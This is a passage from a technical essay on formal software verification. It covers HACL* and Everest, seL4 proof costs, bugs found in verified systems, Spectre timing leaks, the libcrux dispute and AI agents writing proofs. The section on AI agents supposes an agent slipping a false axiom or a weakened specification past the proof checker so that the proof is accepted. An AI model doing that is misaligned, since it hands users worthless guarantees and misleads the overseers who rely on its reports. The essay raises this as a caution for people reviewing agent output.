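The handshake's key derivation was the main technical obstacle. Some of the information that distinguishes one session from another enters only at the end of the calculation, so different sessions may share intermediate keys and a proof cannot treat them separately. The team invented a proof method, *state-separating proofs*, and used it to prove on paper that the final keys are secure if at least one of the secrets used to derive them is. They also built SSProve, a tool for checking such proofs in Rocq. But by then the pandemic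 had made collaboration harder and part of the team had moved on, and nobody connected the paper proof to the code.

Bert13, a later implementation of TLS 1.3 in Rust, filled this gap. Its developers translated the code for three verification tools, then proved the key derivation secure in SSProve, checked the protocol's logic in the symbolic tool ProVerif, and used F\* to show that the code runs without errors and reads messages correctly. Ahman and colleagues regard this as the end-to-end result that was Everest's goal. The result still isn't a single theorem, because the three tools use different models and a person has to judge whether their results fit together.

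### What HACL\* and EverCrypt prove

Everest's cryptographic code had more practical success than its protocol code. HACL\* is a library of algorithms in C, and EverCrypt combines it with assembly code behind one interface. The proofs establish three properties of the code:

- **Memory safety.** The code never reads or writes outside its arrays or uses memory it has released.
- **Functional correctness.** The specification is a short mathematical description of each algorithm.
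- **Secret independence.** Neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses it uses depend on secrets.

Poly1305 shows why the second property matters. Its specification, arithmetic modulo 2¹³⁰ − 5, takes a few lines. Fast code splits each number into five 26-bit pieces, stored in 32-bit words, so that it can postpone carrying from one piece to the next. A mistake in the carrying may affect very few inputs, so random tests can easily miss it. Proving that a single multiplication meets its specification took hundreds of lines.

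The third property is needed because attackers can learn secrets from running times. For example, if a program compares an authentication tag byte by byte and stops at the first difference, the delay reveals how many bytes were right. HACL\* therefore gives secret numbers their own type, with no operations for comparing them, dividing them or using them to index an array, so code with the early exit would not type-check.

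This guarantee applies to the source code. The proof that the types suffice was done on paper for Low\*, and KaRaMeL is unverified. A C compiler may also turn harmless source code into instructions that branch on a secret, and even CompCert's theorem does not rule this out. For assembly code, the Everest team wrote an analyser that tracks secrets through the instructions and proved it sound, so the result does not depend on a compiler. The model covers only branches and memory addresses, so it does not rule out other leaks, such as those through power consumption.

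Functional correctness also does not show that an algorithm is secure. HACL\* correctly implements SHA-1, an obsolete hash function for which feasible attacks exist.

The team needed assembly code for speed. Its first assembly version of AES-GCM, the cipher behind most secure web traffic, ran 3,670 times as fast as its verified C version but was still 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's. The team then verified OpenSSL's own code, which prepares later blocks while it authenticates earlier ones. One researcher was convinced for two days that this code was wrong in a corner case, then found an invariant that proved it correct.

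### Why the small pieces shipped

By 2026, Ahman and colleagues could list these users of Everest's cryptography:

| Where it runs | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Firefox | About 17 algorithms from HACL\*, and assembly code for the key-exchange algorithm Curve25519 |
| Linux kernel | Curve25519 from EverCrypt, for the WireGuard virtual private network |
| Python | Hash functions and the authentication codes built on them |
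| Other projects | Parts of the code in the mbedTLS library, the Tezos blockchain and the ElectionGuard voting software |

Everest's developers report that much of its code has run for years without incident. This is their own account, but the projects are prominent and open source, so others can look for faults.

None of these users adopted the full protocol stack. A cryptographic algorithm has a short, stable specification, and a verified version can replace an unverified one without changes to the rest of the program. Firefox's developers could copy a few files instead of depending on a new library. KaRaMeL produced readable, commented C that they could review as usual and maintain themselves if the researchers left. Speed was also essential, and the verified Curve25519 was the fastest available when it appeared. Mozilla and WireGuard had been interested in an earlier fast version until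 testers found bugs in it.

A complete TLS library has to fit each application's existing interfaces and supply every feature the application needs. Everest's would also have contained an unverified handshake, so adopters would have had much more integration work for an incomplete guarantee. Early versions of Windows' QUIC software did use that handshake. EverCrypt can choose the fastest implementation for each processor, which is safe because all the choices provably compute the same function, but most adopters already had their own code for this and didn't use the feature.

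EverParse, which the team first built for reading TLS messages, became one of its most widely used products. It generates verified C code that checks incoming data against a description of its format. Since 2021, Microsoft's Azure cloud has used this code to check the outer headers of every message that passes through its virtual networks. This removes a common source of vulnerabilities, but it doesn't prove that the surrounding system is secure.

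Some organisations were not satisfied with readable C and would rather verify the source code their engineers write. Microsoft is rewriting its SymCrypt library in Rust and verifying it with Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into a form proof assistants can handle. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) takes the same approach, with Lean as the proof assistant.

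## Estimating what a proof will cost

In 1979, the critics' strongest argument against program proofs was their cost. The seL4 team later published unusually detailed accounts of the cost of verifying a whole kernel, and most estimates for new projects start from them.

### What seL4 cost

Klein and colleagues divide the work as follows:

| Work | Person-years | Main parts |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 | Haskell prototype 2, C code 0.2 |
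| Functional correctness | 20.5 | Tools and libraries 9, specifications 0.5, first refinement proof 8, second refinement proof 3 |
| Fast path | 0.4 | |
| Security theorems | 4.1 | Integrity 0.6, most of the rest confidentiality |
| Binary | 2 | |
| capDL model and its proof | 2 | |

The figures for the fast path, the security theorems and capDL come from week-by-week records. The others are rough estimates, which the team calls conservative.

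The first two rows come to 22.7 person-years, or $362 per line of code. The team expected that repeating the work for a new kernel, with the same methods and existing tools, would take 6 person-years for the proof and 2 for the kernel, or $127 per line.

Other sources give different totals because they add up different parts of this table. The two refinement proofs took 11 person-years, and the whole correctness proof, including tools, took about 20. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives 22 for verifying seL4, a figure that appears to include writing the kernel. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives about 25 for design, documentation, code, proof, research and tools together. None of these totals includes the last four rows. All the work in the table took about 31 person-years.

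Reported lengths of the proof also vary. *Proof Statistics* reports 200,000 manually written lines. Heiser (2025), in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, says that this number includes automatically generated proofs and that people wrote 165,000 lines.

### CompCert, IronFleet and Everest

The two common figures for CompCert are both right, but for different years. Leroy reported 42,000 lines of Rocq and three person-years of work in 2009. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives 50,000 lines and four person-years, and *Compiler verification for fun and profit* (Leroy, 2014) gives 100,000 lines and six person-years. By 2014, CompCert supported two more families of processors, more of the C language and more optimisations.

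Hawblitzel and colleagues report that IronFleet took 3.7 person-years, a single total for inventing the method and applying it to two systems. They don't break the total down, so readers can't tell from it how much work a third system would take.

The effort behind Project Everest is harder to estimate, because dividing a total among its compiler, libraries and proof methods would mean little. But one multiplication in Poly1305 took hundreds of lines of proof, which shows how much work a small piece of code can need.

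### Where the work goes

Invariants took about 6.4 person-years, or 80% of the effort, in seL4's first refinement proof. The second proof took much less effort because the executable specification already resembled the C code and the team could reuse the first proof's invariants. The team behind the UCLA security kernel project of the 1970s also concluded that reasoning about invariants dominated the effort. In five person-years, it finished 90% of its specification and 20% of its code proofs. Completing the safety proof for Verdi's version of Raft took about 45,000 more lines, which included all the invariants in the original description of the protocol.

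Some of the effort replaces debugging. seL4's first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of all these changes fixed bugs. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many were typing mistakes, some of which could crash the kernel or make it insecure.

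The effort also depends on which theorem is being proved. Proving integrity took 7.4 person-months, while proving confidentiality took 40.7. Almost half of the confidentiality work went into removing nondeterministic choices from the specification and updating the existing proofs to match.

### What predicts the effort

To quote a price for a proof, a manager needs something to measure before the proof exists. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) summarises three studies of seL4's records.

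The first study found that the length of a kernel function's formal specification was closely and linearly related to the length of its C code. Function points, a standard measure of software size based on requirements, predicted code length poorly.

Staples and colleagues then compared proof length with effort and again found a linear relationship. Length accounted for about 91% of the variation in effort across the parts of the project they compared.

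Matichuk and colleagues (2015) measured the size of individual theorems and lemmas by the number of distinct definitions in each statement, and found that the length of the proof grew with the square of that number. If a statement with 100 definitions needs 400 lines of proof, one with 200 would need about 1,600. Heiser finds this intuitive, because an invariant that involves more of a system's state can fail in more ways, and more code can break it.

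Together, the studies suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. But they measured different things, and nobody has shown that the size of a lemma's statement corresponds to the size of a whole specification. The constants also differed widely between projects, so a new project can't assume that seL4's will apply.

Matichuk and colleagues' measure also works best with information that is available only after the proof is written. In most cases the relationship was much weaker until they excluded definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. Someone making an estimate must guess which definitions those are, though the seL4 researchers argue that an expert could do this. A separate study of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, although software verification was well represented among those.

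The relationship between proof length and effort may be easier to use. seL4's proof took 11 person-years for 165,000 lines, or 15,000 lines per person-year. The three reports on CompCert give rates between 12,500 and 16,700, although those lines also include the compiler and its language definitions. The two expert teams worked at similar rates with different proof assistants. A team that has proved a representative part of its system can estimate the length of the remaining proof and divide by its own rate to estimate the remaining effort.

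### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

The proof-to-code ratio is the number of lines of proof per line of verified code. It is easy to calculate, so papers often use it to compare verification methods. Heiser objects that it ignores what the proof establishes.

His example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. A weak specification requires only that the result be in ascending order and have the right length, so the function could return 0, 1, 2 for any three numbers. A better one also requires every number in the result to come from the original list. This still allows the function to turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A full specification requires each number to appear equally often in both lists. The code is the same in all three cases, but the proof gets longer each time, so the ratio rises.

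The table gives Heiser's figures in thousands of lines. He took the systems from a published paper but named neither the paper nor the two Verus systems. Ironclad is an earlier project by members of the IronFleet team. The last column, calculated from his figures, is proof size divided by the square of specification size, which is the fairer comparison if the quadratic relationship holds.

| System | Tool | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
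|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Isabelle/HOL | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | Rocq | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | Rocq | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | Dafny | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Unnamed, larger | Verus | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Unnamed, smaller | Verus | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |

By the usual ratio, seL4 needed three times as much proof as SeKVM, but it needed slightly less after allowing for seL4's larger specification. With the same allowance, Ironclad and the larger Verus system needed roughly a third as much proof as seL4 and SeKVM, so solvers seem to save work. Heiser estimates a fivefold saving from a rough reading of a chart.

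The last column isn't a reliable score either. It covers only six systems, and a concise specification makes a proof look inefficient. CertiKOS has the worst figure, but it runs on several cores, which makes its proof harder but not necessarily its specification longer. Heiser is also defending his own project, although the published ratios did contain errors. The paper gave the larger Verus system a ratio of 7.5, but the corrected ratio is 2.3.

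The ratio of proof to code also depends on the programming language. Tu and colleagues say that CompCert's Rocq development was eight times longer than the compiler itself. Leroy's breakdown for 2014 has 15,000 lines of compiler code and about 71,000 lines of theorem statements and proofs, a ratio of 4.7. He estimates that the same compiler would take 60,000 lines of Java, which would lower the ratio to about 1.2.

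### Keeping a proof up to date

Software changes, and De Millo and colleagues doubted that a proof would survive even a one-line edit. The seL4 team has kept its proofs current since 2009 by rechecking them automatically after every change, much as other teams rerun their tests. Klein and colleagues' 2014 paper gives examples of what this took:

| Change | Writing the code | Updating the proof |
|---|---|---|
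| Small local optimisation | About a day | Two or three days |
| System call that combines several existing ones | A day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use capabilities for replying to messages | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last change was small but took 17% as much effort as the original proof. Previously, capabilities had been created and destroyed only under carefully controlled conditions. The new ones were created whenever a program received a message and destroyed after use, which broke invariants throughout the kernel. The invariants a change affects therefore predict the proof effort better than the number of lines it touches. However, the team no longer had to spend time fixing bugs in the verified code.

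Asked whether this work was sustainable, Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote that it was significant but manageable. He called predicting how much work re-proving would take "a bit of a black art". The team limited the work by choosing changes that suited the kernel's design and by trying out new features without proofs first. Outsiders who wanted a verified feature that wasn't already planned had to bring enough funding for it.

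A proof can also stop working when the code hasn't changed. A solver searches for a proof using rules of thumb, and a new version may search in a different order and run out of time. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes this happening to memory-copying code he had proved in SPARK seven years earlier. The latest prover could no longer complete the proof, and he expected a manual repair to take several days. An AI agent repaired it in about an hour. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, but a vendor has little reason to exaggerate this kind of failure.

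Keeping the old version of the tool avoids upgrade work as long as the code never changes. If the code will change, the budget should include time for upgrades, especially if the product will be in service for decades.

### The effect on speed

The seL4 team measured the time to pass a message in one direction through the fast path. The first optimised version, which was unverified, took 224 processor cycles. Verification then uncovered a few rare defects, and the checks added to fix them raised the time to 259 cycles. Further work reduced it to 227, which is 21% more than the 188 cycles of the best unverified version.

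Klein and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version. That version depended on many small optimisations, some specific to one type of processor, and redoing the proof for each was not worth the gain. Much of the difference in speed therefore comes from the effort of maintaining the proof.

Earlier projects lost far more speed. The UCLA team simplified its kernel for the proof, which made it ten times slower. Verisoft, a later German project that aimed to verify everything from the hardware to applications, accepted about a hundredfold slowdown.

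IronFleet's performance gap also reflects how much effort went into optimisation. IronRSL handled about 18,200 requests a second, and its peak throughput was within a factor of 2.4 of an unverified Paxos implementation written in Go. IronKV handled about 28,800 requests a second, which the team considered competitive with Redis, a widely used unverified store.

### An estimate for a 5,000-line component

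Suppose a company wants to write a 5,000-line component in C and prove it functionally correct. At seL4's two rates, the cost is:

- 5,000 × $127 = $635,000, or about 4.6 person-years, if the work goes as the team forecast for a repeat
- 5,000 × $362 = $1.81 million, or about 13 person-years, at the rate seL4 actually cost

The higher rate includes nine person-years spent on tools and libraries, most of which now exist. Excluding that work, seL4 cost about $218 a line, and at that rate the new component would cost $1.1 million. This is probably the best starting estimate for a competent team that has not done this before. A team that had to build equally large tools would pay about $2.3 million, because the cost of the tools would not shrink with the size of the component.

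Several other assumptions could move the estimate:

| Assumption | Effect |
|---|---|
| An engineer costs $250,000 a year, instead of the roughly $139,000 implied by seL4's prices | The range becomes $1.1 to $3.3 million |
| Proof effort grows with the square of the component's size | The lower figure falls to about $0.4 million |
| The component also needs security theorems like seL4's, at $78 a line | Add about $0.4 million |
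| A later change disrupts the invariants as much as seL4's reply capabilities did | Add about $80,000 at the lower rate |

The quadratic relationship gives a lower estimate than linear scaling for this component, which is smaller than seL4, but a higher one for components larger than seL4. For a kernel twice the size of seL4, the forecast for a repeat would rise from 8 person-years to 28, compared with 16 under linear scaling.

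If proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, splitting a component into k equal, independent parts divides the total effort by k. Heiser, who makes this argument, calls it vastly oversimplified, because the parts need specifications of their own and someone must prove that they work together. Splitting also would not have helped with seL4, where almost everything depends on everything else.

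The proof method can matter more than any of these factors. CompCert's researchers tried several ways to verify register allocation. Proving the whole colouring algorithm took 12,000 lines, while a checker for finished colourings took 2,600. A more general checker, which compares the code before and after allocation, took only 800 and works with any allocator.

Invariants took up most of seL4's first refinement proof, so a team should write the specification and main invariants for one difficult function before committing to a price. All these rates are for proofs written by hand, and AI agents may lower them considerably.

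### Verified code and certified code

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, has seven assurance levels. Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb that certification at the sixth level costs $1,000 per line of code. Trustworthy Systems estimates that certifying seL4 at that rate would cost $8.7 million, whereas the kernel and its correctness proof cost about $3.1 million. The proof also gives stronger evidence about the code, because even the seventh level does not require a formal link between the design and the code. The team's 2009 paper mistakenly gave the rule of thumb as $10,000 per line, so comparisons that use that figure overstate the cost of certification tenfold and exaggerate the saving.

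In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Heiser attributes a similar figure to Green Hills, which sells a high-assurance kernel. The figure covered design, implementation, validation, evaluation and certification.

That breadth is the main problem with the comparison. seL4's $362 does not include an outside evaluation or a certificate, which a customer whose regulator demands a certificate would still have to buy. A proof might replace some of the testing and review, but the seL4 figures do not show how much. The price of certification is also a rule of thumb that may come from a single vendor. The price of the proof comes from a university team of specialists who built many of their own tools, and an ordinary company would have to hire or train such people. The evidence shows only that a proof can cost less than the high-assurance development process it might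 partly replace.

Verified code is still more expensive than ordinary code, and the seL4 researchers have given three different figures for the gap:

- **A factor of two** (2014) compares the forecast of 8 person-years for a repeat with a standard cost model's estimate of 4 for a kernel with no special assurance.
- **A factor of two to three** (2016) compares seL4 without its tools with Pistachio, an earlier unverified kernel that took about 6 person-years.
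- **A factor of five** (2017) is roughly what seL4's full cost gives against the same cost model.

Heiser hoped in 2016 to close the gap with Cogent, a language whose compiler generates C along with a proof that the C is correct. On a file system called BilbyFS, verification took 0.6 person-years per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. But the team had fully verified only two operations, about 500 lines. Its Cogent file systems also used about twice as much processor time as handwritten C. Heiser was confident in 2016 that verified software would cost no more than ordinary software within a few years, but in 2025 he did not expect anyone to verify a kernel like seL4 for much less any time soon.

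## Finding what a proof leaves out

A proof gives assurance only about the properties and code it covers. Nearly all the faults later found in CompCert and seL4 were in parts without a proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for the same pattern in three other systems: IronFleet's replication library, Verdi's version of Raft, and Chapar, a data store verified in Rocq. Chapar is meant to provide *causal consistency*, which means that anyone who can see an update can also see the updates that led to it.

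### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The team spent more than eight months on the search. They read the code, specifications and documentation to identify each system's assumptions about its surroundings, then tried to break them. One of their tools changed the operating system's behaviour in ways its rules allow, by reordering and duplicating packets, leaving disk writes half finished, and returning occasional errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

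They found 16 bugs. Most were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and disk.

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The 2020 survey describes faults at the boundary with unverified libraries. That description fits Verdi better than IronFleet, because IronFleet had the least unverified code and no shim-layer bugs.

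The team searched for mistakes in the verified systems' protocols and found none. In four unverified systems in practical use, developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year, with at least one in each system. The totals are not comparable, because the verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features. But protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the proofs seem to have prevented protocol bugs in the verified systems.

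Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, and one of Verdi's could also destroy data. A Verdi server records each event in a log on disk. After every 1,000 events, it saves a snapshot of its whole state and empties the log. To recover from a crash, it loads the snapshot and replays the log. The code erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one. If the server crashed between those two operations, it lost everything that only the old snapshot contained. Deleting the old snapshot last fixes the bug. The verified code relied on the shim layer to preserve the data, so the proof did not cover the order of the disk operations.

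Another crash happened inside code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. When a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader called this function to list the missing entries and ran out of stack memory. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use. The recovering server could crash each new leader in the same way until the whole service stopped.

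The most alarming bug in the tools made IronFleet's build program, NuBuild, accept any program, even one that asserted something false. NuBuild ran Dafny on each file and read its output. Dafny printed a summary with the number of errors, then a second message if the solver, Z3, had crashed. The count included only errors that Z3 had found, so a crash left it at zero. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, recorded a success, and built the program.

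This could easily happen. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 could not start. Even with the right libraries, the operating system might stop Z3 when memory ran short. NuBuild could also spread its work over many machines, so a few files might go unchecked without anyone noticing. IronFleet's developers fixed both bugs. A user can guard against this kind of failure by regularly giving the tools a false statement and checking that they reject it.

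The specification bug in IronFleet was more open to interpretation. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so a server may receive "add 1 to the counter" twice. IronRSL's code recognised duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this check by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not take linearizability to mean running each request only once, and they added a comment saying so. An application programmer who assumed that "linearizable" included that guarantee could have written a faulty program.

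The team then automated this experiment with a tool that disables random pieces of code and reruns the verifier. If the program still passes, either the disabled code was unnecessary or the specification is incomplete. On three IronFleet functions, the tool took 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts on average to rediscover the missing requirement. Together with tests of the shim layer and the verifier, the tool could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

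### Secrets that escape through timing

Fonseca and colleagues left faults in the hardware out of their study. A processor can also follow its manual exactly and still reveal secrets, as researchers showed in 2018 when they published a family of attacks called Spectre. One of them works on code like this:

```
if i < length(a):
    x = a[i]
    y = b[x * 64]
```

1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid values of `i`, so the processor learns to expect that the test will succeed.
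2. The attacker supplies an `i` that is too large. While the processor waits for the length to arrive from memory, it guesses that the test will succeed and runs the next two lines. It reads a secret byte beyond the end of `a`, then copies the part of `b` selected by that byte into its cache.
3. The length arrives. The processor discovers its mistake and discards `x` and `y`, but the copied part of `b` stays in the cache.
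4. The attacker times how long it takes to read each part of `b`. The fastest part reveals the secret byte.

A proof that a program is functionally correct still holds when a cache-timing attack leaks the program's secrets, because the registers and memory end up exactly as the model predicts. The model includes neither the state of the cache nor timing, so no theorem about it can rule out the leak. seL4's confidentiality theorem has the same limit, because it assumes there are no hidden channels.

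The seL4 researchers' answer is *time protection*, which aims to stop one domain from affecting how fast another runs. Ge, Yarom, Chothia and Heiser described an experimental version for seL4 in 2019.

| What the domains share | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Small caches and branch predictors inside the processor core | Clears them whenever it switches domains |
| The moment of the switch, which depends on how long the clearing takes | Waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next domain |
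| Larger caches | Gives each domain memory that occupies a different part of the cache |
| The kernel's own code and data | Gives each domain its own copy of the kernel |
| Interrupts | Delivers a device's interrupts only while the domain that owns the device is running |

The fixed waiting time is necessary because the processor must save modified data before it clears a cache, and saving more data takes longer. Without the fixed wait, a malicious program could modify a lot of data to signal a 1 and very little to signal a 0, and the next domain could read the signal from its own starting time.

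Time protection removes the traces of speculative execution before another domain can measure them, but it doesn't prevent the speculation itself, so it doesn't help when the attacker and the secret are in the same domain. It also needs hardware that lets the kernel clear every piece of shared state inside a core, which many processors don't provide.

In 2023, Sison and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that a generic model of an operating system could prevent these leaks. The model was not seL4's code, and in 2026 Sison still described the extension to seL4's own proofs as unfinished. Users can't yet rely on seL4's theorems for protection against timing attacks.

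### The dispute over libcrux

In 2026, two companies argued publicly over what "verified" meant for the cryptographic library libcrux. It comes from Cryspen, whose chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, helped create miTLS and HACL\*. Some of libcrux is HACL\* code translated into Rust. For newer algorithms, Cryspen's developers write in Rust and use a tool called hax to translate the code into F\* for proof. These algorithms include ML-KEM, which establishes shared keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages, both standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

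In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different ML-DSA keys and signatures from the same seed on two Arm machines. The fault was in unverified fallback code for an instruction that some processors lack. In February 2026, *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, from Symbolic Software, a consultancy that audits cryptographic software, described this fault. A later update to the paper added five more faults in Cryspen's libraries.

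The most serious fault was in unverified code in hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to a public key. Each message needs a different number, called a nonce. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) explains that the library counted messages with a 32-bit integer, which silently returned to zero after 2³² operations, so nonces repeated. Reusing a nonce can let an attacker recover messages or forge new ones. RustSec, which records vulnerabilities in Rust software, rates the fault's severity 9.3 out of 10. The fault resembles the overflow in binary search.

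In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied that verified libraries still have bugs in their unverified parts, and admitted that he had introduced the Arm fault himself. He wrote that HACL\* had followed the same pattern for nine years, with two errors in its specifications and more frequent errors in 1,800 lines of unverified C. He also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux, and did not discuss hpke-rs.

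On the same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) listed three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM:

- **A wrong rounding constant.** To round a division to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor first. The specification for expanding compressed numbers divides by a power of two but added half of 3,329, the divisor for the reverse operation. It therefore expanded 0 to 832 in one case where the answer should be 0.
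- **A missing conversion.** ML-KEM stores polynomials in two forms. The specification for encryption added a polynomial in one form to polynomials in the other, which gives a meaningless result.
- **A false lemma.** It stated that numbers read from 12 bits each fit in a single bit.

The Rust code was correct in the first two cases, and the third error was only in a proof. An attempt to finish the proof would have failed and exposed the error, because correct code does not satisfy a wrong definition. Symbolic Software argued instead that even a finished proof would have established correctness against the wrong definition. More seriously, nobody had completed these checks. By default, the build accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that checked the slow ones.

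Cryspen's own verification status table nevertheless listed the modules as fully verified. Its package description, *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), also listed serialisation and the high-level algorithms as verified. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen accepted a change only after all the code had passed verification. The false lemma is strong evidence against that claim, because a full check should have rejected the lemma.

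Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reported two more faults in the running ML-DSA code. One was in a test meant to reject signatures containing numbers that are too large. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit should have been 130,994, but the code used 262,066. The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the test never rejected anything. A dishonest signer could therefore create signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected. The build skipped proofs for both faulty modules. Cryspen fixed both faults in March.

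The same post reported that a definition of multiplication used in proofs about code for Intel processors computed x × x instead of x × y. Symbolic Software concluded that every proof built on this definition was unsound. That seems too strong, because the solver was given only a list of unproved rules describing ordinary multiplication, not the definition itself. If those rules are right, proofs that use only them still apply to the real instruction. But the rules contradict the definition, so a proof that used both could establish any statement, even a false one.

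*Verification Theatre*, a 2026 paper by Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, counts 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. None of the reported faults was in running code with a completed proof, so Bhargavan's statement holds in that narrow sense. But Cryspen's public account of which proofs were complete was wrong, and a customer could not have known this without inspecting the build settings.

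The companies also disagree about how Cryspen treated the reports. Symbolic Software (2026) says that Cryspen closed its four proposed fixes, called its disclosures irresponsible, blocked it from the project, and then used the fixes without giving credit. Bhargavan asked reviewers to report vulnerabilities privately and to be patient while they were investigated. An advisory from Cryspen (2026), published on 12 February and revised later that month, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults. Both companies have commercial interests here. Cryspen sells high-assurance software, while Symbolic Software sells audits and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May. Readers can check the technical points themselves, because the code and proofs are public.

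### Questions to ask about a verified system

These cases suggest seven questions for anyone judging a claim of verification:

1. Which property does the theorem establish? IronRSL's theorem allows the same request to run twice.
2. Which code does it cover, and does an automated build check the whole proof? A list of verified modules is not enough, as libcrux showed.
3. Does the proof apply to the source code or the binary? A compiler can introduce faults, including timing leaks, that the source does not have.
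4. Which configuration does it cover? seL4's theorems differ between processors and build settings.
5. What does it assume? Verdi's data loss came from an assumption about the disk.
6. Who reviewed the specification? Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who did not write it also write tests for it.
7. What tests cover everything else? They should concentrate on the code next to the verified part, where most of the bugs in Verdi and Chapar were.

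| Question | CompCert | seL4 | IronFleet | miTLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Compiled code behaves like the source, if the source never goes wrong | Functional correctness, plus integrity and confidentiality in some configurations | Safety and conditional liveness, without a guarantee that each request runs only once | Data stays confidential, and the receiver accepts only a prefix of what the sender sent |
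| Code covered | Most of the path from C to assembly, partly through verified checkers | The kernel's C code, except boot code | Protocols and host programs, except the short main loop | About 5,000 lines of F# |
| Level | Assembly language; the separate tool Valex checks the binary | C, and the binary on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V | Dafny source | F# source |
| Configuration | Supported processors, without unproved language extensions | Listed build settings on one processor core | Single-threaded hosts; IronRSL cannot restore lost memory from disk | miTLS at both ends, with strong algorithms |
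| Main assumptions | Definitions of C and assembly; Rocq, OCaml, assembler and linker | Assembly code, cache management, well-behaved devices, no timing channels | Nobody tampers with packets; Dafny, .NET and Windows work correctly | Long-term keys are secret; the cryptography is strong; the calculations on paper are right |
| Review of the specification | Monniaux and Boulmé audited the trusted parts | The team proved security theorems about it | Fonseca and colleagues examined it and found the gap over duplicate requests | The developers' failed proof exposed the triple handshake attack |
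| Tests of the rest | Csmith's random programs; users' own system tests | Testing, use, and an audit of unverified code before version 17.0.0 | Fonseca and colleagues' tests of the shim layer and tools | Connections to ordinary browsers and servers |

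## Having AI agents write the proofs

The seL4 team took 11 person-years to write 165,000 lines of proof. In 2026, AI agents working on a different kernel produced that many lines about every ten days. An *agent* here is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results.

### How the loop works

The agent writes a proof and runs the proof assistant on it. The proof assistant either accepts the proof or returns an error, such as a goal that the proof leaves unproved. The agent reads the error, changes the proof and tries again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called writing proofs one of the best applications for language models because the proof assistant rejects any false step a model invents.

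Suppose an agent has to prove that binary search never crashes on a computer with 32-bit integers. It will get stuck on the goal `low + high` ≤ 2³¹ − 1, which is false for very large arrays. Retrying can't help, so the agent has to change something other than the proof:

| Change | Does the checker accept the result? | What the theorem is then worth |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the midpoint as `low + (high - low) / 2` | Yes | Its full value, for the corrected code |
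| Require the array to have at most 2³⁰ elements | Yes | Its value depends on callers respecting the limit |
| Add an axiom that the sum never overflows | Yes | Nothing, because the axiom is false |

A proof checker doesn't establish whether an agent's changes to the code, specification or axioms are what the user wanted. Whoever runs the agent therefore has to control changes to the code and the specification, and list the axioms the final theorem depends on.

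### A theorem about what the console prints

xv6 is a small Unix-like kernel that MIT wrote for teaching. It has processes, a file system and device drivers, and it runs on several processor cores at once. Its developers did not design it for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified its 6,657 lines of C and assembly code with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The work took 102 days, including the time to build a new proof framework, MachCSL. The proof comes to about 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

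The proof is about the bytes that the build produces, which include 8,725 processor instructions, so it doesn't rely on the compiler or linker being correct. It uses RISC-V International's formal definition of the processor, which covers address translation, the TLB, interrupts and privilege levels. The two researchers added models of shared memory, the disk, other devices and power failures. The proof therefore covers several things that seL4's proofs assume, such as the boot code, the assembly code and the disk's direct access to memory.

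The main theorem describes what someone at the console can see. After the system starts and the user types `echo hello world`, the only output the system may produce is `hello world` or one of a list of errors. For example, the shell may report that it could not start the program because memory had run out. The theorem also covers other commands:

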